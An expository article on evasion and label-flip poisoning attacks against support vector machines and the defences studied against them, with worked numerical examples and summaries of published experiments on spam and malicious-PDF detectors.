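# Defences for support vector machines against evasion

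## What is a support vector machine, and how is one evaded?

A support vector machine (SVM) is a machine-learning method that sorts inputs into two classes. It places a boundary between the classes, as far as possible from the training examples on either side. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories developed the modern form in the 1990s, and it became a common choice for spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion detectors. In each of these uses, someone gains when the classifier makes a mistake. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that an already trained classifier mislabels it, as when a spammer rewrites a message to get it past a filter. Defences against evasion change how the SVM learns, so that the attacker has to make larger changes or cannot succeed at all.

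### The linear machine

An SVM works on a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) that describes the input. These are the input features: pixel values for an image, say, or word counts for an email. A linear SVM multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds an offset b:

f(x) = w·x + b

A positive score means class +1 and a negative score means class −1. In security work, +1 is usually the malicious class. The boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0, which is a line with two features and a hyperplane with more.

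Many boundaries may separate the same training examples. The SVM solution is the one with the widest margin, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, define as the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Doubling w and b doubles every score without moving the boundary, so by convention w and b are scaled to make the nearest examples score exactly +1 or −1. The margin then equals 1/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. The widest margin therefore comes from the shortest w for which every positive training example scores at least +1 and every negative one scores at most −1.

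Real data seldom separate that cleanly, and the usual "soft-margin" SVM puts a price on violations. The price is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where y is the true label. An example with y = +1 and a score of 1.4 costs nothing. With a score of 0.3 it costs 0.7, although the classifier still gets it right, and with a score of −0.5 it costs 1.5. Training solves

minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

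over w and b. The first term, the regulariser, favours a wide margin. The constant C sets how much weight the violations carry against it.

At the solution, w is a weighted sum of training examples, w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with each αᵢ between 0 and C. Examples beyond the margin have αᵢ = 0, so deleting them from the training set would not move the boundary. The remaining examples, which lie on the margin or on the wrong side of it, are the support vectors.

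A wide margin gives some protection against evasion, but the margin is a Euclidean distance defined by the training examples. An attacker starts from their own input, and the changes they can make to it may have little to do with Euclidean distance.

### Kernels, and three kinds of space

A straight boundary often separates the classes poorly. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that returns the inner product of two inputs after some mapping φ into another space, k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), without computing φ. Training needs only these inner products, so the SVM can find a flat boundary in the new space that corresponds to a curved one in the original feature space. The score becomes f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b. The most common choice for curved boundaries is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²). Its value falls as the distance between x and x′ grows, and the constant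 γ controls how fast. Its φ maps inputs into a space with infinitely many dimensions.

An evasion attack therefore involves up to three spaces. The problem space contains the real objects, such as PDF files. The input space contains the numerical features extracted from those objects, and the kernel implicitly maps these features into kernel space. Some authors use "feature space" to mean the input space, while others use it to mean kernel space.

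The attacker has to deliver an object in problem space, such as an email or a file. A point in kernel space cannot be sent, and a list of input features may correspond to no working file. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists turning altered features back into a feasible object among the main difficulties of evasion in cybersecurity. How hard this is depends on the features. If they are word counts, the attacker adds words. If they are overlapping character sequences (n-grams), a single edit changes several features together, and it may be impossible to produce the exact list the attacker wants. For such cases, Biggio and colleagues suggest altering the real object a little at every step of the attack and keeping its features as close as possible to the ones the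 attacker wants.

### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input and leaves the trained classifier as it is. Suppose a spam filter has learned a high weight for the word "cheap". If the spammer writes "che4p" instead, the count for "cheap" drops to zero and the spam score falls, but the reader still understands the message. The spammer can also add words typical of legitimate mail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces work on this kind of attack against linear spam filters back to 2004, a decade before adversarial examples for neural networks made the subject famous.

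Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. Suppose the filter retrains every week on newly reported spam, and the spammer sends messages full of ordinary business words, which recipients report. The next version of the filter treats "invoice" and "meeting" as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. Flipping the labels of existing training examples is also poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning of a spam classifier to 2008.

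Poisoning and evasion need different defences. To resist poisoning, the learner has to cope with training data that are partly false. Evasion can succeed even when the training data are clean, because the boundary runs too close to inputs that an attacker can reach.

### How far is it to the boundary?

For a linear classifier one can work out exactly how close is too close. Let the attacker add a change δ to the input x. The new score is

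f(x + δ) = f(x) + w·δ

so reaching the boundary takes a change with w·δ = −f(x). How large such a δ has to be depends on how one measures size, that is, on the norm. For any norm there is a largest score change that the attacker can cause per unit of input change. That number is the dual norm of the weights:

‖w‖\* = the maximum of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

A change of size ‖δ‖ moves the score by at most ‖w‖\*‖δ‖, and some direction achieves this maximum. The smallest change that brings x to the boundary therefore has size

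|f(x)| / ‖w‖\*

Most work on SVM evasion limits the attacker's change with one of three norms. Under the Euclidean norm, the best direction is along w, and the dual norm is also Euclidean. The maximum norm allows every feature to change by up to the same amount, so the attacker moves each one as far as possible in the harmful direction, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The sum norm limits the total change across all features, so the attacker does best by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is that absolute weight.

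Take w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and the point x = (1, 1). The score is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

| Norm that limits the change | Dual norm of w | Distance to the boundary | Change that gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1 | 1.4 | (−0.84, −1.12) |
| Maximum | 1.4 | 1 | (−1, −1) |
| Sum | 0.8 | 1.75 | (0, −1.75) |

All three changes bring the score to exactly zero, and a slightly larger change in the same direction flips the label. The numbers in the distance column are not comparable because each is measured in a different norm. The change of size 1 in the maximum norm, for example, has a Euclidean length of about 1.41, slightly longer than the Euclidean optimum. A claim that a classifier withstands "changes of size 1" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the norm.

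The right norm depends on which changes are hard for the attacker to make. Biggio and Roli report that, on images, a limit in the Euclidean or maximum norm produces a faint blur over all the pixels, while a limit in the sum norm produces a few strongly altered pixels, like salt-and-pepper noise. A spammer has to keep the message readable, so the natural measure is the number of altered words, which is closer to the sum norm.

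The formula assumes an attacker who can move every feature freely in both directions, which real attackers often cannot do. If the features in the example are counts, they cannot go below zero. The attacker with a sum-norm limit then lowers the second feature from 1 to 0, still has a score of 0.6, and must lower the first feature to 0 as well, for a total change of 2 instead of 1.75. If the counts can only rise, this attacker cannot evade the classifier, because both weights are positive. Under such restrictions, the formula gives a lower limit on how much the attacker must change.

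### Evading a kernel machine

There is no such formula for kernel SVMs in general, because their boundaries can curve and even close up around a class. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used a search instead. Vassilev and colleagues credit this group and Szegedy and co-workers, who studied neural networks, with independently discovering gradient-based evasion in 2013.

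The attack follows a scheme that Biggio, Fumera and Roli set out for attacks on classifiers in general in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in 2014). The defender writes down the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, then derives the best attack that these allow.

The attacker tries to make the score of a malicious input as low as possible. Crossing the boundary would be enough in principle, but the defender could undo an attack that only just crosses it by shifting the decision threshold a little. The attacker can change only inputs at test time, and must keep each one within a distance d_max of the original and within any limits the application imposes. Biggio and colleagues considered two levels of knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained classifier, while one with limited knowledge knows the input features and the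 type of classifier but has neither the trained weights nor the training data.

In the second case the attacker builds a substitute model. They collect similar data, submit them to the target classifier if it accepts queries, record the labels it returns, and train their own SVM on the result. Then they attack the substitute and hope that the altered input also fools the target. Aiming for a very low score helps here, because an input deep inside the substitute's wrong class can still fool the target when the two models differ somewhat. Substitutes have also worked outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who evaded Proofpoint's commercial email protection using insights from a substitute they had trained.

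The search itself is gradient descent. The gradient of the score shows in which direction the score rises fastest, and the attacker steps the other way. For a linear SVM the gradient is w everywhere. For the RBF kernel it is

∇f(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)

so each step moves the input away from nearby malicious support vectors and towards nearby benign ones. If a step leaves the permitted region, the attacker projects the point back to the edge of it. The loop ends when the score stops improving. With features that take only whole numbers, the attacker instead changes the feature with the largest gradient component, provided that the change is permissible and does lower the score.

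Following the gradient can fail because a curved score may have local minima on the malicious side. Also, far from all the training examples, every RBF term is close to zero, so the score flattens out near b and the gradient gives almost no information about which way to move. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which they called mimicry, that rewards the attacker for moving towards regions where benign examples are dense. In a test on handwritten digits, a linear SVM trained on 100 images mistook an altered "3" for a "7" with or without the term. The altered image hardly resembled a 7 without the term, but was a blend of the two digits with it.

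### The PDF experiment

The main test concerned malicious PDF files, and much of the later work on SVMs uses the same elements. Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious files from a public collection called Contagio and 500 benign files from the web. They averaged results over five random splits of the files, each with 500 for training and 500 for testing. The features were counts of structural keywords, about 100 distinct keywords per split, with each count capped at 100.

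Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, while adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise keyword counts. Attack strength was the number of keywords added, from 0 to 50. For each strength, the researchers reported the share of malicious files that the classifier missed when its threshold was set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of benign files. In the limited-knowledge setting, the attacker trained the substitute on 100 files that the target classifier had labelled.

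When the attacker had perfect knowledge and used no mimicry, the linear SVM missed nearly all malicious files after 5 to 10 keywords were added. The choice of C made no difference. Because the gradient of a linear score is constant, the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next. The sum-norm attacker in the worked example behaves the same way, making all its changes to one heavily weighted feature. A detector that relies on a few keywords typical of benign files can be evaded with few changes, however accurate it was before the attack.

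The SVM with an RBF kernel held out longer, but partly because the attack was weak. Adding mimicry made evasion of the RBF machine (at γ = 1) markedly more successful under perfect knowledge. Against the linear SVM, mimicry made evasion harder because it led the attack away from a more direct path. Attackers with limited knowledge succeeded only slightly less often than those with access to the real classifier.

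This result is dated as evidence about malware detection today. The data set was small, with roughly 250 benign files in the test half, so a 0.5% false-alarm threshold amounts to about one file. The attack also operated on keyword counts rather than on the PDFs themselves, on the plausible argument that anyone can insert comments or pages into a PDF to match those counts. Still, the result shows convincingly that a standard SVM with standard training can score well on unmodified files and fail after a handful of additions.

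Earlier in 2013, Šrndić and Laskov, who also co-wrote the evasion paper, had reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDFs past an RBF SVM. They suspected that the nonlinear mapping was the reason. Biggio and Roli call that hypothesis wrong. The earlier attack suited linear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method to evade nonlinear detectors as well.

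### Security evaluation curves

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal how vulnerable a classifier is to evasion, because cross-validation and similar methods assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Biggio and colleagues point out that an adversary who adapts to the classifier breaks that assumption. They propose simulating attacks before deployment and repeating the test with increasingly strong attacks.

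The result is a security evaluation curve, which plots accuracy or the detection rate against the strength of the attack, such as d_max. The left end of the curve is the ordinary test result. A classifier that starts higher may also drop faster, in which case the better choice depends on how strong an attack the defender expects.

For a linear SVM and an unrestricted attacker, the distance formula gives the curve directly. The classifier from before gives three malicious points, (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), scores of 1.4, 1.2 and 0.7. Since w has Euclidean length 1, these scores are also the points' Euclidean distances to the boundary. The detection rate stays at 100% until the attacker can make changes of size 0.7, where it falls to two thirds. It then falls to one third at 1.2 and to zero at 1.4.

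Biggio and Roli give an example in which a single point on the curve would have been misleading. Their group attacked the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot. The system uses SVMs to recognise 28 kinds of object from features computed by a neural network. One version rejected any input that lay too far from the training examples. This helped against small changes to the image, but it caused a few extra errors when nobody was attacking. It was useless against larger changes, because the network's features for the altered image had become indistinguishable from those of the class the attacker wanted.

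The curves for kernel machines need more caution because they come from a search that may get stuck. In the PDF experiment, neural networks at first looked much more robust than SVMs because gradient descent could not start in flat regions of the score. Adding the mimicry term let the attack leave those regions. Biggio and colleagues say the perfect-knowledge setting gives a lower bound on a classifier's performance under attack, which is true only if the search finds the best attack. Otherwise the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest permitted change, is below the plotted curve by an amount the curve does not show.

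## What did Biggio et al. (2011) and Xiao et al. (2015) defend against?

Both papers concern flipped training labels, so they address poisoning, not evasion. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, assume an adversary who controls some of the training data and wants to subvert what the SVM learns. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, let the attacker relabel a limited number of training examples, while the test inputs stay unchanged.

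Citations sometimes don't distinguish poisoning from evasion. *Potential adversarial samples for white-box attacks* (Nazemi and Fieguth, 2019), which studies small changes that fool neural networks, cites Biggio et al. (2011) alongside two evasion papers as work that evaluated SVMs against "adversarial attacks". The phrase is accurate if it includes poisoning, but in a paper about altered images most readers will take it to mean evasion.

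Label flipping is a realistic threat. Xiao and colleagues point out that a spammer can open an account with the mail provider whose filter they want to corrupt, then mislabel the messages it receives. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDFs, asked its users to check its classifications, so anyone could submit wrong labels.

### The kernel-matrix correction of 2011

The 2011 defence changes the optimisation problem that determines the weights αᵢ of the training examples. A standard SVM can find them by solving

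minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ Qᵢⱼ − Σᵢ αᵢ

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ = 0. Here Qᵢⱼ = yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), so Q is the kernel matrix with each entry multiplied by the labels of the two examples it compares. A wrong label reverses the sign of a whole row and column of Q, except for the entry where they cross.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov suppose that each label flips independently with the same probability μ. To see what this does to Q, write a possible flip as a factor sᵢ, which is −1 with probability μ and +1 otherwise. The entry Qᵢⱼ then becomes sᵢ sⱼ Qᵢⱼ. The average of each factor is 1 − 2μ, and for two different examples the factors are independent, so the average entry is

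(1 − 2μ)² Qᵢⱼ = (1 − 4μ(1 − μ)) Qᵢⱼ

On the diagonal, both factors belong to the same example, and sᵢ² is always 1, so the diagonal entries stay the same while all the others shrink. The defence is to train an ordinary SVM on this averaged matrix.

With μ = 0.1, two labels are both right or both wrong with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and exactly one is wrong with probability 0.18. The entry keeps its sign in the first case and changes it in the second, so its average value is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 times the original. The formula gives the same number, 1 − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9.

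The averaged matrix equals 0.64 times the old matrix plus 0.36 times its diagonal, which adds the term 0.18 Σᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) αᵢ² to the training objective. With an RBF kernel, k(xᵢ, xᵢ) is always 1, so the term is 0.18 times the sum of the squared weights. Putting a total weight of 1 on a single training example gives a penalty of 0.18, while spreading it equally over ten examples gives a penalty of 0.018. Training therefore favours solutions in which more examples become support vectors and each has only a little influence, so an attacker gains less by flipping one label.

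At the extreme, μ = 0.5, the labels are pure noise and every off-diagonal entry is zero. If both classes have equally many examples and the kernel is RBF, all the αᵢ are equal, and the classifier only compares an input's total similarity to one class with its total similarity to the other. Larger values of μ thus make the SVM more stable but less able to concentrate on the difficult examples.

Demontis, Biggio and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination* that this method, from their own group's earlier work, is a heuristic. Solving the problem for an average matrix does not minimise the average error over possible flips, let alone the error under the worst flips. The derivation also assumes random, independent mistakes, whereas an attacker chooses which labels to flip. To set μ, the defender has to estimate how many labels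 are wrong.

In a small test by Demontis and colleagues, the correction helped only a little. They drew 60 training points and 40 test points from two overlapping clouds in the plane, then flipped 18 training labels, or 30%, with an attack designed to rotate the boundary as far as possible. The standard SVM's test error rose from 3% to 60%. The corrected SVM's rose from 5% to 48%, hardly better than guessing. They set the correction to μ(1 − μ) = 0.1, which corresponds to a flip probability of about 11%, roughly a third of the actual rate. This makes the test harsh, though a defender who does not know the attacker's budget could easily underestimate the flip rate in the same way.

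### The label-flip attacks of 2015

Xiao and colleagues mainly contribute attacks. Their attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, may flip at most L labels, and pays the same price for each flip. Let y be the true labels and z the labels after the attack, and let f_z be the SVM trained on z. The attacker solves

maximise ½‖w_z‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f_z(xᵢ))

over all z that differ from y in at most L places. The SVM learns from the false labels, but the hinge loss in this formula uses the true ones, because the attacker wants a classifier that gets the real classes wrong.

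Each candidate z requires training a new SVM, and the number of candidates is enormous. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 labels out of 200. The problem is NP-hard, so the paper offers four heuristics:

- **alfa** looks for false labels that the original SVM fits badly and a new SVM can fit well. It alternates between training the new SVM and choosing the flips, allowing fractional flips along the way. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, had introduced this attack in 2012.
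- **alfa-cr** treats the labels as continuous numbers and follows the gradient of the attacker's objective, retraining the SVM after each step. It converts the result to real flips one label at a time.
- **alfa-tilt** generates many sets of flips and keeps the one that rotates the boundary most. It prefers examples that the original SVM classifies confidently, since these had no influence before and gain a lot of it once their labels are wrong. An earlier version appeared in the 2011 paper.
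- **Correlated clusters** starts from single flips and grows them into sets by random changes, keeping those that raise the error most. It takes much more computing time than alfa or alfa-tilt.

The first experiments used two artificial two-dimensional data sets, one with a straight boundary between the classes and one with a parabolic boundary. Each had 200 training and 800 test examples, and the attacker flipped 20 labels. For comparison, the researchers also flipped the labels nearest to the boundary, those farthest from it, and the most harmful of ten random selections.

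| Attack | Linear SVM, straight boundary | RBF SVM, straight boundary | RBF SVM, parabolic boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25% | 2.25% | 2.5% |
| Random | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.875% |
| Nearest | 4.125% | 6.25% | 6% |
| Farthest | 4.875% | 2.375% | 2.875% |
| alfa | 4.875% | 10.375% | 14.625% |
| alfa-cr | 8% | 14.5% | 13.125% |
| alfa-tilt | 5.125% | 16.375% | 8.625% |
| Correlated clusters | 10% | 11.875% | 21.75% |

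No heuristic is best in every case, and each gives only a lower limit on the damage that 20 flips can do. Still, chosen flips do much more damage than random ones. On the parabolic data, the best attack causes almost four times the error of the best random selection.

Xiao and colleagues then tested the attacks on five public data sets, with 500 training and 500 test examples from each. When the attacker flipped 20% of the labels, the four heuristics pushed the test error close to 50% in the worst cases, which is about the error of random guessing when two classes are equally common. With the three simple strategies, the error barely reached 30%.

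The most useful result for a defender is that, in the table, the RBF machine does worse than the linear one on the data where a straight boundary is right. Earlier theory had recommended bounded kernels such as RBF because they limit how far a single training point can move the solution. But a bounded kernel limits the effect of extreme feature values, and this attacker leaves feature values unchanged. A flexible boundary is also easier to bend with a few false labels.

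The paper proposes two defences but tests neither. The first borrows from SVMs designed for random label errors, and the second simulates the attacker during training so that the classifier learns from data that already contains the most damaging label errors. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses the second approach in a method called FLORAL, which alternates between poisoning the labels of influential training points and updating a kernel SVM to recover. Its experiments include the alfa and alfa-tilt attacks.

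### The infinity-norm SVM and a guarantee against flips

Demontis and colleagues kept the aim of the 2011 correction, which was to even out the influence of the training examples, but pursued it directly. Their infinity-norm SVM uses the score g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b, where the αᵢ may now be positive or negative, and solves

minimise maxᵢ |αᵢ| + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

The first term depends only on the largest weight. If one example has a weight of 0.3, raising any other weight to 0.3 does not increase this term, so the solution tends to give many examples the same maximum weight. The problem is a linear program and can also use similarity functions that are not strictly valid kernels.

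With the 60 training points described above, the infinity-norm SVM's test error rose from 3% to 15% under attack, compared with 60% for the standard SVM and 48% for the 2011 correction. A least-squares SVM, which replaces the hinge loss with a squared error and so gives nearly every example some weight, rose from 3% to 38%. The ranking fits the idea that spreading influence evenly across examples protects against flipped labels. But with 40 test points, an error of 3% is a single mistake. The researchers also set C to 0.01 for the infinity-norm and least-squares machines and to 1 for the other two. Equal values of C would not have made the comparison fair either, because the objectives differ, but the test cannot separate the effect of the new penalty from that of stronger regularisation.

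Demontis and colleagues provide broader evidence on real data, using six public data sets and a collection of about 12,000 malicious and 5,000 benign PDFs, described by how often each of 736 JavaScript functions occurs. They varied both C and the share of flipped labels. The infinity-norm SVM was the most accurate under alfa-tilt on the PDFs, and they judge it more secure on the other sets too. For the 2011 correction, they list the settings μ(1 − μ) = 0.05 and 0.5. The second is impossible because μ(1 − μ) never exceeds 0.25, so either it is a misprint or those runs did not test the method as derived.

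The theoretical support for the infinity-norm SVM rests on a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) that links regularisation to protection against bounded changes in the inputs. The theorem does not cover label flips, which change y and leave x unchanged. Demontis and colleagues argue that a few flips resemble a sparse disturbance, which is a plausible analogy.

An exact guarantee against label flips exists for the special case where C is small enough. The score of a test input t then reduces, up to a constant, to Σᵢ yᵢ k(t, xᵢ), the sum of the training labels, each multiplied by its example's similarity to t. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) includes a proof that the attacker's best strategy is then greedy, which is to flip the label that contributes most to the current prediction, then the next, until the prediction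 changes. Suppose the contributions are 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, for a total of 7. Flipping the largest lowers the total to 1, and flipping one of the 2s as well lowers it to −3, so changing this prediction takes two flips. This easy calculation depends on every example having the same weight, a condition that the 2011 correction also approaches as μ nears 0.5.

### Does any of this help against evasion?

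Neither the 2011 correction nor the 2017 machine was designed to defend against evasion, and both would probably help little. They even out the weights α of the training examples, but an evading attacker exploits uneven weights across the input features, which for a linear SVM are given by the vector w.

Two training points are enough to show the difference. Let (2, 1) be malicious and (−2, −1) benign. A standard linear SVM gives both points the weight α = 0.1, so they have equal influence. The feature weights are w = (0.4, 0.2), with b = 0, and the malicious point scores 1. An attacker with a sum-norm limit changes only the first feature and reaches the boundary after lowering it by 1/0.4 = 2.5.

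With μ = 0.1, the 2011 correction lowers the off-diagonal entries of Q from 5 to 3.2 and leaves the diagonal entries at 5. If C is large enough, both values of α rise from 0.1 to about 0.122. The feature weights grow in proportion, to about (0.49, 0.24), and the boundary does not move, so the attacker still needs a change of 2.5. The infinity-norm SVM does no better, because any weighted sum of these two training points gives the first feature twice the weight of the second.

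A defender who cares about evasion would choose w = (1/3, 1/3) instead. These weights give both training points the same scores as before, but the attacker must now make a total change of 3. Finding them requires limiting the largest feature weight, as in Sec-SVM, a malware detector from the same group. The penalty has the same mathematical form as in the infinity-norm SVM of 2017, but it applies to a different list of numbers.

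The two problems also differ in which training points are vulnerable. According to *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, small changes to the inputs matter for points close to the boundary, while flipped labels can do harm both near the boundary and far from it. This is consistent with alfa-tilt's tendency to select confidently classified examples.

A label-flip defence might still improve robust accuracy on some data set by accident, for instance by producing a smoother boundary, but it could equally reduce it. Demontis and colleagues leave the trade-off between robustness to poisoning and robustness to evasion to future work. The certificate against label flips does not cover this trade-off either, since it holds the test input fixed.

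### Where the evasion defences came from

The introduction to the 2015 paper keeps the two literatures apart. Against poisoning, Xiao and colleagues list methods that remove suspicious training data, combine several classifiers or use robust statistics. Against evasion, they say, researchers have mostly built knowledge of the attacker's possible changes into the learning algorithm. The works they cite for this give a better ancestry for SVM evasion defences than either label-flip paper:

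- Dalvi and co-workers (2004) modelled classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters inputs. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) developed the game approach further.
- Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained classifiers to withstand the deletion of features, and Teo and co-workers (2008) extended the idea to other known transformations of the input.
- Kołcz and Teo (2009) reweighted features to make classifiers more robust, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) combined several classifiers for the same purpose.

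To these one should add the theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, on which Demontis and colleagues draw.

A different 2011 paper with Biggio as first author, *Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011), does deal with attacks at test time. Biggio and colleagues observe that an adversary may evade detection or flood a system with false alarms. They model how the data distribution changes under attack and use that model to design the classifier. Xiao and colleagues accordingly list the paper among the evasion defences.

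Biggio, Fumera and Roli concentrate on generative classifiers rather than SVMs. These classifiers estimate how the data of each class are distributed and assign an input to the class that explains it better. An assumption about the attacker is easy to build into such a model, as a change to the estimated distribution of the malicious class. An SVM learns only the boundary between classes, so it has no such distribution to adjust. The paper's two case studies, on biometric identity checks and spam filtering, are therefore relevant to evasion in general, not to SVMs in particular. The SVM paper of the same year does not address evasion.

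## How is a support vector machine trained against the worst bounded change?

The designer decides how far an attacker can move an input, then looks for the weights that do best after the most harmful move within that limit. Let δᵢ be a change to training example xᵢ. The uncertainty set U contains every combination of changes (δ₁, …, δ_m) to the m training examples that the defender wants to withstand. Training then solves

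minimise over w and b: the maximum over (δ₁, …, δ_m) in U of ½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ + δᵢ))

Training against the worst bounded change is a min–max problem, in which the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence. The labels stay fixed, and the real training data can be entirely clean. The altered copies of that data represent inputs the classifier will receive in use.

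Following the formula literally means computing a new attack every time training adjusts the weights. This step is unnecessary for a linear SVM, because the distance argument from the first section gives a closed-form expression for the outcome of the best attack.

### The robust hinge loss

The simplest uncertainty set has a per-sample budget, which limits the change to each example to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε. Changing one example doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change another, so we can work out the worst case for each example separately and add up the results.

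The hinge loss rises as y f(x) falls, so the attacker pushes y f(x) down as far as possible. The furthest drop is ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is again the dual norm of the weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

max(0, 1 − y f(x) + ε‖w‖\*)

This is the robust hinge loss. In the running example, with w = (0.6, 0.8), the malicious point (1, 1) scores 1.4 and has no ordinary hinge loss. With ε = 0.5, the loss rises to 1 − 1.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 under the Euclidean norm and to 1 − 1.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.3 under the maximum norm, but stays at zero under the sum norm. After the worst permitted change, the point scores 0.9, 0.7 and 1 respectively, so it remains on the malicious side. A robust loss below 1 means that no permitted change can flip the predicted label of that training example.

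Dividing scores by ‖w‖\* turns them into distances from the boundary. An ordinary SVM assigns zero loss to a correctly classified example if its distance is at least 1/‖w‖\*. The robust loss is zero only if the distance is at least 1/‖w‖\* + ε. Increasing ‖w‖\* can shrink the first term towards zero, but it does not change ε.

### Why training stays convex

The ordinary SVM objective is convex, and it stays convex when the loss is computed for the worst allowed changes. For any fixed set of changes, the loss is a convex function of w and b, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. This holds for every uncertainty set, including those for which the inner maximum has no formula. Any local minimum of a convex objective is also a global minimum, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

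Under the Euclidean norm, the robust problem is a second-order cone program, a standard type of convex problem that generic solvers handle. Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, write it with one extra variable t, which must be at least as large as ‖w‖₂:

minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + εt, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ‖w‖₂ ≤ t

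Here ξᵢ is the robust loss of example i. Under the maximum and sum norms, linear constraints can express the dual norm, so the problem remains a quadratic program, as for the ordinary SVM.

Solving the cone program takes longer than ordinary SVM training. To shorten it, Nguyen and colleagues look for examples whose whole ball of permitted changes is certain to lie on one side of the margin. The weight αᵢ of such an example is already known to be either 0 or C, so the solver can treat it as a constant. They report that this method reaches the same solution in much less training time.

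In the robust SVM, w points in the same direction as the usual weighted sum d = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ but is shorter by ε Σᵢ αᵢ. If the defender sets ε so large that this amount exceeds the length of d, the solution is w = 0, and the classifier gives every input the same score.

### How the norm shapes the weights

An ordinary linear SVM trained on the previous section's two points, a malicious one at (2, 1) and a benign one at (−2, −1), has weights (0.4, 0.2). With robust training at ε = 1 and C large enough for both points to reach zero robust loss, the attacker's smallest successful change to the malicious point depends on the norm as follows.

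| Norm that limits the change | Weights after robust training | Change needed against the ordinary SVM | Change needed against the robust SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (0.72, 0.36) | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Maximum | (1, 0) | 1.67 | 2 |
| Sum | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 3 |

Training with the sum norm evens out the weights, which gives the boundary recommended in the previous section, while training with the maximum norm drops the weaker feature. A defender who trains with the wrong norm may well make evasion easier. For example, dropping the weaker feature gives the weights (1, 0), which a sum-norm attacker can evade with a change of only 2, less than the ordinary SVM requires.

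Robust training brings no benefit in the Euclidean row, because the ordinary SVM already maximises the Euclidean distance to the nearest example. Requiring an extra distance of 1 from every example does not change which boundary is best. This holds for any data set whose classes are far enough apart for a boundary to lie at the required distance from every example, provided that C is large and all examples have the same budget. With a budget above 2.24, the balls around the two points overlap, so no boundary can be far enough from both, and the solution is w = 0.

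### The early versions and their assumptions

Much of the early work dealt with imprecise or missing measurements rather than attackers. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) assumes that the designer knows only the mean and covariance of each class, that is, where its examples are centred and how they spread. It minimises the highest probability of error that any distribution with those values allows. The uncertainty concerns each class as a whole rather than individual examples. In a talk the same year, *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, El Ghaoui (2002) connected SVMs with robust linear programming, a method for finding solutions that remain valid when the numbers in the constraints are uncertain.

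El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis followed in 2003 with a technical report, *Robust Classification with Interval Data*, in which each feature j may lie anywhere within a distance rⱼ of its recorded value. For a linear classifier, the worst values in these intervals lower the score by Σⱼ rⱼ|wⱼ|. If all the intervals are equally wide, this is the maximum-norm budget described above. Also in 2003, Trafalis and Alwazzi studied bounded input changes for a version of the SVM that linear programming can solve. Their paper, *Robust optimization in support vector machine training with bounded errors*, gave preliminary results.

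Bi and Zhang, in *Support Vector Classification with Input Data Uncertainty* (2004), are easy to mistake for part of this line. They too assume that each true input lies within a distance δᵢ of the recorded one. But they then move every example in the direction that helps the classifier, which gives the loss

max(0, 1 − y f(x) − δ‖w‖₂)

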